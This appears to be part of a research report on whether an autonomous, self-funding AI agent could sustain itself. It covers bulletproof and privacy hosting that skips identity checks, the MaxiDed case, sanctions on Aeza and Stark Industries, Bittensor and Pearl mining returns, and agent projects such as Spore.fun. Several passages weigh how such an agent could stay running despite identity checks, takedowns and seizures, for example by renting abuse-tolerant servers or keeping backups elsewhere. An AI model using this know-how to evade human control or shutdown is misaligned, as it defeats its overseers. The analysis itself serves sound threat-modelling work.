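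A self-sustaining agent would fail a "Know Your Agent" check unless somebody agreed to take responsibility for it, which somebody might do for a fee. If the large GPU sellers required a credential from such a check, the company that issued an agent's credential could revoke it and cut the agent off from all of those sellers at once.

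## Hosting companies that take cryptocurrency and skip identity checks

An API-dependent agent pays someone else to run its model, so it does not need a GPU marketplace. A small server is enough, and hosting companies of every size rent those out. The cheapest kind is usually a virtual private server (VPS), a share of a physical machine that works like a separate computer. A dedicated server is a whole machine rented to one customer. Many hosts also sell domain names, which an agent would need for its own website.

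Some of these companies accept cryptocurrency, some ask customers for very little identifying information, and some ignore complaints about what their customers do. A host can do any one of these without the others.

| Group | What it asks of a customer | What it does about complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary host that accepts cryptocurrency | Its usual sign-up, sometimes with an identity check | Passes them on, and suspends customers who don't fix the problem |
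| Privacy host | Often little more than an e-mail address | Typically obeys the courts of its own country |
| Bulletproof host | Little that would help an investigator | Ignores or obstructs them, or moves the customer to a new address |

Bulletproof hosts differ from the others mainly in intent. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, defines a bulletproof host as one that knowingly markets and leases infrastructure to cybercriminals. Some demand burdensome paperwork before they consider taking anything down. A privacy host may know just as little about its customers, but it usually switches off a server when a court orders it to.

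The best figures come from bulletproof hosts because police have seized their records. These figures are biased as estimates for the other two groups, where most customers have less reason to expect a raid.

### Who can cut off a host

A hosting company may own none of the machines it rents out. Even one with its own servers relies on several suppliers.

| Supplier | What the host gets | If the supplier withdraws |
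|---|---|---|
| Data centre or larger host | Machines, power and space | The servers stop |
| Upstream network | A connection to the rest of the internet | The servers run, but nobody can reach them |
| Address registry or leasing company | IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines online | The host has to move its customers to new addresses |
| Domain registrar | A readable name for a website | Visitors can't find the site by that name |

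Bulletproof hosts have adapted to this dependence. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) describes an older, "monolithic" type of host that has its own block of IP addresses. Complaints accumulate against its network, upstream companies end their contracts, and its frequent changes of supplier are visible in public routing data. "Agile" hosts rent from legitimate companies instead, so their customers' abuse is mixed with ordinary traffic.

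A host that has its own network can also get around filters that block its network number. According to CISA, it can get a new number from an internet registry within two to five business days and move its old IP addresses to it.

### Inside MaxiDed

MaxiDed was an agile host registered in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analyses the restored database, which covers more than seven years of offers, orders and payments. Two of the researchers worked for the Dutch police. The team checked the records against archived copies of MaxiDed's website, its suppliers' prices and a wiretap that ran for over two years.

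MaxiDed was a marketplace where 14 outside merchants copied server offers from legitimate hosting companies, often from their auction pages. The merchants added a markup and selected which of 12 listed kinds of abuse they would tolerate. Customers paid in advance and saw only MaxiDed's name. The merchant then bought the server from the legitimate company, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale.

This let MaxiDed draw its servers from 394 upstream companies. Fifteen of them hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers it sold, and 57 hosted 80%. Merchants listed 14,931 abuse-tolerant packages over the years, but customers bought only 3,066 of them, some more than once. If one upstream company had stopped supplying servers, merchants could have switched to many others.

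The upstream companies would also have struggled to recognise MaxiDed's customers. Earlier detection methods relied on legitimate companies listing, in a public directory, the addresses they had passed on to resellers. Noroozian and colleagues checked 220 abuse-tolerant servers at 22 reputable companies and found such a record for only 24%. None of the records mentioned MaxiDed. In 2016, the blocklist that flagged the most of MaxiDed's addresses included only 85 of 985.

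MaxiDed's payments were more vulnerable than its servers. It tried 23 payment methods, and PayPal became difficult to use in 2015. Bitcoin eventually brought in about 39% of its $3.4 million in revenue. But MaxiDed paid its merchants only through two conventional online payment services, so even when customers paid in bitcoin, it depended on companies that could have refused its business. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency also depends indirectly on such companies if its host owes rent in dollars or euros.

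MaxiDed made only about $280,000 in profit over the whole period, before staff and office costs. Its owners also used the platform to run a file-sharing service, which left nearly $400,000 in bills unpaid. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that authorities could do more by raising such a host's costs or closing the platform than by pursuing its suppliers one at a time.

To raise those costs, CISA urges internet providers to vet new customers with proof of identity, bank details confirmed by a one-cent payment, and a code the customer must send back. If upstream companies did this, a host that didn't check its own customers' identities would still have to identify itself. The checks might not stop a merchant who buys servers at retail under a real name, but they would make it harder for that merchant to return after a ban.

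### What the markup buys

The markup for servers that allowed abuse was smaller at MaxiDed than the reputation of bulletproof hosting suggests. The median VPS there cost $35 a month if its terms allowed abuse and $25 if they didn't, a markup of 40%. For dedicated servers, the medians were $146 and $95, a markup of 54%. The markup was larger for the riskiest uses.

MaxiDed's customers got little protection for their money. Upstream companies shut down 2,656 of 14,256 servers before the prepaid period ended. MaxiDed gave no refund when this happened, and it sometimes charged for help. In one exchange, it asked a customer for a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on.

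The shares cut off early look similar across risk levels, but the leases differ in length. If a share *p* of servers is lost during a lease of *T* days, and the risk is constant, the daily risk is

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

The table applies this to Noroozian and colleagues' figures, using the median lease for *T*.

| Riskiest use that the terms allowed | Median price per month | Median lease | Cut off early | Daily risk |
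|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 15.7% | 0.19% |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18.2% | 0.22% |
| Chained VPNs, servers for sharing downloads | $55 | 90 days | 23.0% | 0.29% |
| Automated spam, gambling, counterfeit medicines | $108 | 61 days | 19.6% | 0.36% |
| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15.4% | 0.36% |
| Faking the source of traffic | $174 | 31 days | 19.2% | 0.69% |

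A server in the bottom row was more than three times as likely to disappear on a given day as one in the top row. Customers managed this risk by renting for shorter periods and treating servers as disposable. Noroozian and colleagues therefore consider the name "bulletproof" misleading and prefer "agile abuse enablers".

Some of the servers in the top row also belonged to customers who broke the rules without paying for permission, so a customer who followed the rules probably faced a risk below 0.19% a day. Even at 0.19%, a server would last nearly 18 months on average before being cut off, which is long enough for an agent that keeps a copy of its notes elsewhere.

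An agent would have reason to pay the markup only if its work drew complaints, which may be true of some agents that commit no serious crime. One package on MaxiDed explicitly allowed XRumer, a program that automatically registers accounts and posts spam links to raise a website's search ranking. An agent that mass-produced web pages could draw similar complaints.

### Sanctions and seizures

Governments have moved against several of these hosts since the start of 2025.

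| Host | Date of first sanctions | Who imposed them | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers, Russia | 11 February 2025 | US, UK, Australia | Supplied the LockBit ransomware group |
| Stark Industries, UK-registered | 20 May 2025 | EU | Hosted Russian cyberattacks |
| Aeza Group, Russia | 1 July 2025 | US | Hosted ransomware, password-stealing software and a drug market |
| Media Land, Russia | 19 November 2025 | US, UK, Australia | Supplied several ransomware groups |

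US officials alleged that Zservers leased IP addresses and other services to LockBit's affiliates, according to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025). LockBit's attacks had extracted more than $120 million from thousands of victims, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Zservers had machines in Russia, the US, Bulgaria, the Netherlands and Finland, according to ForkLog, so even this Russian host depended partly on machines that Western authorities could reach.

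A first round of sanctions may achieve little, as the case of **Aeza** shows. The US Treasury sanctioned the company, four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British branch that leased out IP addresses (*Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*). The sanctions froze any property they had in the US and barred Americans from dealing with them. The security company Silent Push then detected Aeza's infrastructure moving to a different network.

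In November the US sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that Aeza had allegedly used for the move, along with firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan. According to Security Affairs' *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops*, one of the people sanctioned had allegedly set up front companies and payment channels to hide Aeza's role. Aeza therefore kept operating for at least part of the time between the two rounds of sanctions.

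**Media Land** had served criminals for almost a decade, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. The agency names LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta among the company's customers. The UK government (2025) froze the assets of Media Land, a related company called ML.Cloud and four people. The freeze is poor evidence that any customer lost a server, because an asset freeze can't switch off machines in Russia.

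The American listing also included a Bitcoin address belonging to Media Land's director, according to Crypto News Australia's *Australia, U.S., and U.K. Sanction Russian Cybercrime Infrastructure and Crypto Laundering Network*. Payment companies can automatically screen for such addresses, and stablecoin issuers could freeze coins held at them. Exchanges and other sellers might then refuse money from an agent that kept paying a sanctioned host.

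**Stark Industries** lost machines only after a criminal investigation. According to FIOD, the Dutch financial crime investigator, most of the sanctioned firm's equipment passed to a new Dutch company around the date of the sanctions, and a second Dutch firm provided the internet connection (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Investigators call the new company a front. FIOD did not name the companies, but research by the security firm Recorded Future points to Stark Industries and a successor called WorkTitans.

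In May 2026, a year after the sanctions, Dutch authorities arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. One of the men, who founded the firm that allegedly provided the connection, denies wrongdoing. He says he cut ties with the sanctioned individuals after the EU listed them, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that customers then received a message saying the data on their servers was permanently lost. An agent that kept its only wallet keys on one of those servers would have lost access to its savings, even if it had broken no law, and investigators who had the disks might have gained access to them.

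Sanctions have since spread to sellers of infrastructure other than servers. In July 2026 the US sanctioned First VPN Service, which sells ways to hide an internet connection, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

### How much GPU hardware these hosts have

Indirect evidence suggests that these companies offer few GPUs. The American announcement about Aeza and the British one about Media Land describe servers and IP addresses but don't mention GPUs. This evidence is weak because officials had little reason to list hardware that played no part in the alleged crimes.

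MaxiDed's median abuse-tolerant dedicated server cost $146 a month, whereas in November 2026 a single RTX 4090 cost about $259 a month on Akash and a single H100 about $1,966. The one MaxiDed machine that Noroozian and colleagues describe in detail has an Intel Xeon, an ordinary server processor. MaxiDed closed before large language models created today's demand for GPUs, so its catalogue can't show what similar hosts stock now. Ordinary hosts that accept cryptocurrency may well have some GPU servers.

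Bulletproof hosts are also likely to have few large GPUs for economic reasons. Agile hosts resell legitimate companies' spare capacity, but H100s without a contract were sold out for much of 2026. Sanctions prohibit American companies from supplying goods to a listed host without a licence, which makes it harder for the host to buy its own GPUs.

Prepayment would be a bigger problem for the customer. When upstream companies cut off MaxiDed servers whose terms allowed automated spam, customers lost a median of 13 prepaid days. Those days are worth about $63 on a $146-a-month server, but about $6,800 on eight H100s at Akash's price of $524 a day. MaxiDed's 54% markup would also add about $8,500 a month to the rent, so a self-hosting agent could hardly treat such a machine as disposable.

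A server without a GPU can still run a model, but slowly, because its memory is much slower than a GPU's. If its memory delivered 50 GB a second, a dedicated server could generate at most about 17 tokens a second with Mistral Small 4, which uses about 3 GB of weights per token, and about three with Qwen3-32B, which uses all 16 GB of its weights for each token.

Reading a long text also takes time. A 10,000-token web page needs about 120 trillion operations in Mistral Small 4, which takes two minutes on a processor that performs a trillion per second. So an agent with simple tasks and no need for fast responses could host a small model without a GPU, but an agent that needs a trillion-parameter model would have to get its compute elsewhere.

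### A cheap home for an API-dependent agent

Ordinary processors are enough for an agent that uses its model through an API. At MaxiDed's median prices, a VPS cost about $6 a week, or $8 if its terms allowed abuse. The blog-writing agent in the earlier example had about $32 a week left after paying for its model, so it could have afforded either, plus a second server as a backup.

Two servers from one host may fail together, though less often because of a shared upstream company than one might expect. If MaxiDed's abuse-tolerant servers had been spread evenly within the groups of 15, 42 and 337 upstream companies, two chosen at random would have shared an upstream company about 2% of the time. The real figure was probably higher, because the spread was uneven. Both servers would also have depended on MaxiDed for renewals and support, which ended after a single police operation.

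A cheap server also has to reach the agent's customers and its model service. CISA advises internet providers and other organisations to block addresses with a record of abuse, while taking care not to cut off legitimate users. If an agent rented from a notorious host, the companies it needed could refuse its traffic because of abuse by the host's other customers, even if the agent had a working server and plenty of money. An ordinary host that accepts cryptocurrency would be cheaper and less likely to cause this problem, but it could ask for identification and would probably act on complaints.

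## Whether an agent could earn its rent by serving models for tokens

With a wallet, an agent can pay for compute and, on some token networks, sell it. These networks pay anyone who runs AI models for them or lends them a GPU. A self-hosting agent could rent a machine on one market, use it to earn tokens on another, and pay the rent with those tokens, without a bank account or customers of its own.

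Bittensor is the best-known network of this kind, and its token, TAO, had a market value of about $2.4 billion in spring 2026. A preprint about Pearl, a smaller network, includes estimates of what rented cards earned.

### How Bittensor turns work into tokens

Bittensor has up to 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. One subnet, Chutes, serves open-weight models, and another, Lium, rents out GPUs. A subnet's owner decides what work counts. "Miners" do the work, and "validators" test it and score each miner. Token holders can stake their tokens, which means locking them up behind a validator in return for part of its income. A validator with more stake has more influence over the scores.

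Each subnet pays out every 360 blocks by default, or about every 72 minutes. For each miner, the blockchain finds the highest score that validators with about half the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that level. It then weights the scores by stake and adds them up:

$$R_j = \sum_i S_i \min(W_{ij}, \bar{W}_j)$$

Here *W<sub>ij</sub>* is validator *i*'s score for miner *j*, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the validator's stake, and the bar marks the highest score with enough support. Each miner's pay is proportional to its *R*. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives an example with three validators and three miners.

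| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A's score | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B's score | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C's score | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score with enough support | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Without the limit, the miner favoured by Validator A would have received 33.5%. The limit stops one large validator from enriching its own miner, but it doesn't stop a group of validators that together hold most of the stake.

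By default, the owner gets 18% of the payout, miners get 41%, and validators and their stakers get 41%. They all receive the subnet's own token, alpha, rather than TAO. A miner that owes rent in dollars must therefore sell its alpha for TAO in the subnet's trading pool and then sell the TAO.

The blockchain also creates new TAO, mostly to support those pools. In December 2025 the amount halved from 7,200 to 3,600 TAO a day. Fortune (2025) reported that the price of TAO had fallen 5.5% in 24 hours, to $272. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor*, a report from the cryptocurrency firm FalconX, reports that the halving left miners' alpha rewards unchanged. The halving could still lower miners' income, because less new TAO now flows into the pools where they sell their alpha.

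### How subnets compete for TAO

A subnet that receives more new TAO has a deeper pool, and the blockchain itself sometimes buys its alpha. The rules for dividing the new TAO have changed repeatedly.

| Period | What determined a subnet's share |
|---|---|
| Until February 2025 | Votes of the 64 largest validators |
| February to November 2025 | The price of its alpha |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | TAO staked in the subnet minus TAO withdrawn |
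| May to June 2026 | The same net flow, minus subsidies from the blockchain |
| From 23 June 2026 | The price of its alpha, with a penalty for withholding miners' pay |
| From 27 July 2026 | The same, with a further cut for weaker subnets |

The flow-based rules gave owners a reason to pay miners less. Miners sell their alpha to cover costs, which takes TAO out of the pool, so an owner could protect the subnet's share by withholding miners' pay. Gaspar reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were withholding at least 99% of that pay, and 20 were withholding none. An agent that had joined a subnet at random would probably have earned almost nothing.

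The June rules reduce a subnet's share in proportion to the miners' pay it withholds. The July rules, described in Taostats' *How emission is determined*, then multiply each share *s* by

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\theta/s)^3}$$

and rescale the results. By default, θ is the 32nd-largest share. A subnet with twice that share keeps 89% of it before rescaling, and one with half keeps only 11%. This hurts miners on small subnets, where a newcomer would face the least competition.

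The rules could easily change again. According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, any two of three key holders can upgrade or pause the blockchain without a vote of token holders.

### Getting a slot and keeping it

Anyone with a wallet and enough TAO can register as a miner without identifying themselves. But the machine is easy to find, because the miner publishes its internet address on the blockchain so that validators can reach it. An investigator could use the address to identify the hosting company.

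A subnet normally has 256 slots. When it is full, each newcomer replaces the lowest earner that isn't a recent arrival. Recent arrivals are protected for about 13.7 hours by default, though many subnets protect them for longer, according to Bittensor's *Mining*. Validators may take a while to find a new miner, and an established miner earns more than an identical newcomer. A miner whose rented machine failed could lose its slot and have to pay to register again.

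The registration fee rises by 26% after each registration and halves every 72 minutes. Three registrations almost exactly double it (1.26<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2), so a fee above the minimum stays level only if about three newcomers register every 72 minutes. On a full subnet, that means about 60 evictions a day.

The fee also absorbs profit. Bittensor's *Registration burn* explains that a miner will pay up to the amount they expect a slot to return. By default, the fee can range from 0.0005 to 100 TAO (about 14 cents to $27,500 at a TAO price of $275). The miner normally can't get it back, although some subnets treat part of it as a deposit that the miner can earn back by working.

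### Whether better work earns more

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined how closely rewards followed performance. It used 6.66 million daily records from all 64 subnets that existed at the time, covering 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Lui and Sun both work at FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets controlled a majority of the stake, so a few validators could largely decide what every miner earned. Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%.

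For miners, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.10–0.30, so performance explained at most 9% of the variation in pay. The correlation between a miner's own stake and its reward was 0.50–0.80. Lui and Sun conclude that stake matters much more than quality.

Those numbers are weaker evidence for miners than they appear. The formula for miners' pay uses the validators' stake, not the miners' own. Bittensor also adds a miner's earnings to its stake, so successful miners would hold more stake even if holding it earned them nothing. The performance measure, called "trust", measures how far validators agreed about a miner, so a miner that they all considered poor could score highly.

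The study is also out of date. Bittensor introduced subnet tokens the day after the study's data ended, the number of subnets has since doubled, and Bittensor no longer calculates miners' trust scores. Even so, the data give an agent little reason to assume that serving a model better would earn it proportionally more money.

### The dispute over outside revenue

If the people buying miners' tokens are mostly investors, miners' income depends more on the token's popularity than on demand for AI. Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (March 2026) argued that Chutes, the subnet with the largest share of new TAO, received $22–40 in subsidies for every dollar from customers.

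Most of those who give higher revenue figures have an interest in Bittensor's success. Seth Bloomberg wrote *Bittensor's AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR* for Unsupervised Capital, a fund that holds TAO, and also wrote the reply to Pine in TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal*. BlockEden.xyz, which published *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026), sells services to blockchain developers. Gaspar owns a Bittensor data business and says he will benefit if his report increases interest in the network. James's *Why Chutes?* recommends the subnet to investors.

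| Source | Revenue | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pine Analytics | $1.3–2.4 million a year | Chutes' outside customers, with the upper figure from its team |
| James | about $3 million a year | Chutes, from about $61,000 a week |
| Bloomberg's reply | $5.2 million a year | Chutes, from $1.3 million in 90 days |
| Pine Analytics | $3–15 million a year | Outside revenue of the whole network |
| Gaspar | over $17 million a year | Fees for registering subnets and for transactions |
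| Bloomberg, autumn 2025 | $20 million a year | Chutes, Targon and Lium combined |
| BlockEden.xyz | $43 million in one quarter | Customers' payments to all subnets |

The $43 million figure is the hardest to believe. BlockEden.xyz cites other websites for it, DefiLlama's *TAO* credits a firm called Canonical Labs, and neither shows how the total was calculated. The highest estimates in the table for Chutes, Targon and Lium come to about $5.2 million a quarter. Other subnets would have had to earn nearly $38 million that quarter, and BlockEden.xyz doesn't name any that did.

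Gaspar's figure counts fees from people taking part in Bittensor, not from customers buying AI services. Even Bloomberg's $20 million may include some money that was already circulating inside the network, because he says Lium's first customers were miners on other subnets, who probably paid for GPUs partly from their own token rewards. More than half of his total, $10.4 million, is a projection for Targon by its own team.

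Pine's estimate of the subsidy has problems too. Chutes' 14.4% share of new TAO was worth about $52 million a year at $275 per TAO, but that TAO goes to the trading pool, not directly to the miners. The share may also have been out of date, because a TAO Daily article had already called it unusually low on 12 March. In his reply, Bloomberg says the share had fallen to zero, although miners still received alpha. A later worked example from Taostats shows it had recovered to 11.15%.

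The alpha that miners receive is a better measure of the subsidy. Chutes creates 7,200 alpha a day for participants, and miners get 41% of it, or 2,952. At 0.0786 TAO each, the price in the Taostats example, and Pine's $275 per TAO, miners would earn about $23 million a year. The prices come from different months, and miners couldn't sell that much alpha without pushing its price down. Even if the lower price halved their income, they would still earn more than twice Bloomberg's estimate of Chutes' revenue.

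The figures in Bloomberg's older article support Pine's general point, for the wider market, that token holders were paying for most of the work. He puts new TAO at about $2.25 million a day, apparently for the whole network, and the three compute subnets received nearly 20% of it. Their share comes to about $164 million a year, or eight times the revenue he gives for them.

Pine also claims that without the subsidy, Chutes would cost 1.6–3.5 times as much as its centralized competitors. That doesn't follow, because Pine treats the whole $52 million as the cost of serving models, including the shares that go to owners, validators and stakers. The miners' 41% alone would come to about $0.58 per million words or word-pieces processed, less than the $0.88 that Pine gives for one competitor, Together AI. The cost also depends on Chutes' claimed output, which Own Your Mind, a personal website,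 considers inflated.

Bittensor's next halving comes when 15.75 million TAO exist, according to its documentation. There were about 11.2 million in August 2026, so at 3,600 new TAO a day the halving is more than three years away. Pine had expected it sooner, in late 2026 or 2027, and thought it would put more financial pressure on miners. However, the oldest subnet tokens could have their own first halvings as early as 2027, and those would cut miners' pay directly.

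The subsidy is more useful to an API-dependent agent, which can buy cheap answers from Chutes without taking on any of the miners' risks.

### When a subnet's owner leaves

In April 2026, Covenant, the AI company behind three of the 15 most valuable subnets, left Bittensor. One of them, Templar, had just trained a 72-billion-parameter model with more than 70 contributors working over the internet. Value the Markets' *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token* lists Covenant's complaints, including the suspension of payments to its subnets. Covenant also accused Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, of having too much control. Gaspar says Steeves dispelled many of the allegations, but the two-of-three key arrangement gives some support to the complaint about central control.

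Covenant sold tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, according to *Bittensor and TAO*, a post on a personal blog. Gaspar reports that the three subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost instantly and that TAO fell 24% within hours. If the 40% drop was measured in TAO, the worst-hit token would have lost about 54% of its value in dollars, while a miner holding it would have owed the same rent as the day before.

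Miners can reduce this risk by selling their tokens as soon as they receive them. But an agent that depended on one subnet would still have to find other work quickly and pay another registration fee if the subnet's owner left.

### Pearl and the returns on rented cards

Pearl's miners compete by multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. AI models do a lot of the same arithmetic, and Pearl's promoters say mining can do useful AI work at the same time. Abhinaba Basu tested that claim in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, a June 2026 preprint.

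Basu examined 8,012 machines belonging to the 15 largest miners in AlphaPool, a mining pool with about 21% of Pearl's computing power. All the machines could have run AI models. An agent with a few rented cards would be competing with operators that had hundreds each on average.

Basu found no sign of AI work in alpha-miner, which he identifies as the dominant mining program. He searched its text and found 4,803 terms related to mining and none related to common AI software. While running, the program used 2.7–3.7 GB of GPU memory, far too little for a large model. He acknowledges that such a search can miss hidden code and that a small model might fit in that much memory.

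The more important reason for the lack of AI work is that Pearl checks whether miners multiplied the matrices correctly, but not where the numbers came from. The network accepted random numbers in 44 submissions from Basu's own mining software. He estimates that running a model at the same time would slow mining by 10–30%, so a miner paid only for mining has good reason not to run one. Together AI does sell cheap answers subsidized by Pearl revenue, but it produces them on separate GPUs. Basu concludes that Pearl's network, equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090s, does no useful AI work. That conclusion goes further than his evidence, which comes mainly from one pool and one program.

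A self-sustaining agent would care more about whether mining was profitable. Basu estimates returns from −1% to +67% with PRL, Pearl's token, at $0.76, but he uses rents near the bottom of the market. The last two columns below repeat the calculation using the median Vast.ai rents from his preprint.

| Card | Basu's rent per hour | Return | Median rent per hour | Return at median rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
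| RTX 3060 Ti | $0.10 | +67% | $0.18 (all budget cards) | −7% |
| RTX 3090 | $0.20 | −1% | $0.34 | −42% |
| RTX 4090 | $0.55 | +22% | $0.94 | −29% |
| H100 | $1.50 | +9% | $4.18 | −61% |

An agent that always found a bargain might have made money, but one that paid the typical rent would have lost money on every card. The results also depend heavily on the price of PRL, which rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and then fell to $0.61 within ten days in May. An RTX 3090 rented for $0.20 an hour returned 121% with PRL at $1.70 but lost 72% with PRL at $0.21.

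Basu estimates that miners across the whole network earn $1.63 million a day and spend $1.54 million, a ratio of about 1.06. The cost estimate assumes that every miner rents hardware at $0.20 an hour per RTX 3090 equivalent, but many probably own their cards and pay much less.

In his own trial, Basu mined for about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s, spent about $5.70 and received 1.2477 PRL. He reports a loss of $5.44, but at his stated price of $0.76 per PRL, the tokens were worth $0.95 and the loss was about $4.75. The $5.44 figure fits a price of $0.21, which he appears to have used in an earlier draft. The corrected loss is still a return of −83%, far below the −1% in his table. Delayed payments from the pool might explain some of the difference.

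The preprint has a single author and had not yet passed peer review, so its profit estimates need independent confirmation. The finding that Pearl accepts random numbers is much better supported, because Pearl's designers also say this.

Mining also raised the rents miners paid. Basu finds that on Vast.ai, rents for budget cards rose 38% and the share of these cards in use rose from 57% to 94%. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which miners used less, rose about 15%, so he attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. This assumes that rents for both kinds of GPU would have risen equally without Pearl. The timing supports a link, since RTX 3090 rents had been steady for six months and then rose 90% in the two weeks after alpha-miner's public release.

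### Income per GPU-hour minus rent

If a network pays out *E* tokens an hour, each worth *p* dollars, and divides them equally among *N* similar GPUs, a renter who pays *r* dollars an hour makes

$$\text{profit per GPU-hour} = \frac{E\,p}{N} - r$$

By Basu's figures for all of Pearl, each card earned about 21 cents an hour and cost 20, leaving a profit of about one cent. That profit would have to cover the agent's other costs, because a card that mines full-time isn't running the agent's model. To pay for eight H100s on Akash at $524 a day, the agent would need to mine on nearly 1,900 cards, which would cost about $9,000 a day to rent.

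Even this small profit would attract more miners. Since the network pays out roughly the same number of tokens however many GPUs join, each newcomer reduces everyone else's share. Miners would keep joining until the next one could no longer expect a profit. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a similar process in Bitcoin, where more efficient miners replace those that leave.

A renter can stop making a profit well before new cards stop joining, because owners have lower running costs. Basu's estimates imply that an RTX 3090 uses about 350 watts, which costs 5.3 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If people with otherwise idle cards kept joining until they earned only enough to cover their electricity, Pearl would grow to about 1.3 million cards. A renter still paying 20 cents an hour would then lose about three-quarters of its rent.

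Rents would probably respond first. An owner can mine with a card or rent it out, and won't accept much less rent than the card could earn from mining. When mining pays well, owners withdraw cards from the market or raise their prices. If mining and renting out pay an owner equally and the marketplace takes a commission, a renter who mines on the card loses about as much as the commission.

The renter might still profit on average if owners accepted lower rent in exchange for a steady income in dollars. But it would earn that profit by taking the risk that the token's price falls, which an agent with small reserves is badly placed to do.

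Bittensor's miners face similar competition. Bloomberg says many of the suppliers to its compute subnets are data centres whose GPUs are waiting for long-term customers. They too can accept low pay for hardware that would otherwise sit idle. The $23 million a year estimated above for Chutes' miners would rent about 970 H100s for a year at Akash's November price, but James says Chutes has more than 10,000 GPU nodes. Many probably use cheaper cards, and his figure is promotional, but the average income per GPU still seems unlikely to cover the rent on an H100.

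### When the loop could still pay

A renter could profit for a while if a token's price rose faster than new miners arrived, as Pearl's did in May 2026. The renter would need to get a card before other miners took them all, and 97% of the RTX 3090s on Vast.ai were soon in use. A fixed-price lease from before the boom would help. At the earlier rent of $0.15 an hour, an RTX 3090 would have returned about 32% with PRL at $0.76, for as long as the lease lasted.

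Better software could also give an agent an advantage. Miners on Bittensor compete on the quality or speed of their work, so an agent that got 30% more out of the same GPU could make money where others only broke even. It would have to keep improving its software as competitors caught up. An agent that could do this reliably might earn more by selling its engineering skills directly to customers.

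Selling idle GPU time is the most plausible use of these networks for a self-hosting agent, since any income from it reduces the rent the agent has to earn elsewhere. An RTX 3090 that mined Pearl 70% of the time would have earned about 14 cents an hour on average at Basu's rates, or roughly 70% of a $0.20 hourly rent. Pearl suits this arrangement better than Bittensor because a Pearl miner can stop at any moment, while a Bittensor miner that kept going offline could lose its slot.

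The agent would still have to earn the rest of its rent from other work.

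## Agents that were set up to pay their own bills

Several projects have built agents that must bring in money or stop running. Spore.fun's agents sold their own tokens, Conway's Automaton pays for servers in stablecoins, and the OpenLife experiment gave six agents a fixed sum each to cover their running costs. OpenLife provides the best evidence because it reports both the agents' budgets and their earnings.

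| Project | Start | Starting money | Outside income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun | December 2024 | Sales of the agents' own tokens | Token buyers | One of 14 agents still running in May 2025 |
| Automaton | February 2026 | Whoever starts the agent | No reliable total | Number still running unknown |
| OpenLife | March 2026 | $600 for each agent | One sale, for $5, by mid-June | All six needed an allowance |

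### Spore.fun and the meme coin market

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, the network of hardware-protected machines, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a four-month study of it, based on 17,214 posts by the original agent on X, payments traced on the Solana blockchain and two interviews with the developers.

Each agent issued a "meme coin", a token with no product behind it, and promoted it on X. The agent used the money to rent protected machines from Phala, where its model also ran. It could create offspring once its token's "fully diluted valuation", the latest price multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist, reached $500,000. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, shut itself down. Hu and Rong say its leftover money went to a shared treasury, but Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025), in *A hybrid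 marketplace of ideas*, say it went to the agent's parent.

This kind of valuation is a poor measure of how much an agent can spend. If a token has a billion units, a single trade at a twentieth of a cent gives it a valuation of $500,000, but nobody could sell all the units at that price.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, and all of them had died by 18 May 2025. The original was still running, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet. The wallet balance would rent eight H100s on Akash for about seven months at November 2026 prices. But the study doesn't report running costs or which coins the wallet held, so the agent may have been covering its costs or spending money from the first weeks of trading.

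Nearly all of the money seems to have come from speculators. Buyers received a token that might rise in price and, according to Chaffer and colleagues, a vote on the design of the agent's offspring, but no service. The agent's main visible work was publicity, and over 94% of its posts were replies to other accounts. Hu and Rong conclude that hype affected the agents' survival more than any trait in their original design. Speculation is a poor basis for paying rent because when traders lose interest in meme coins, every agent that depends on those coins loses income at once.

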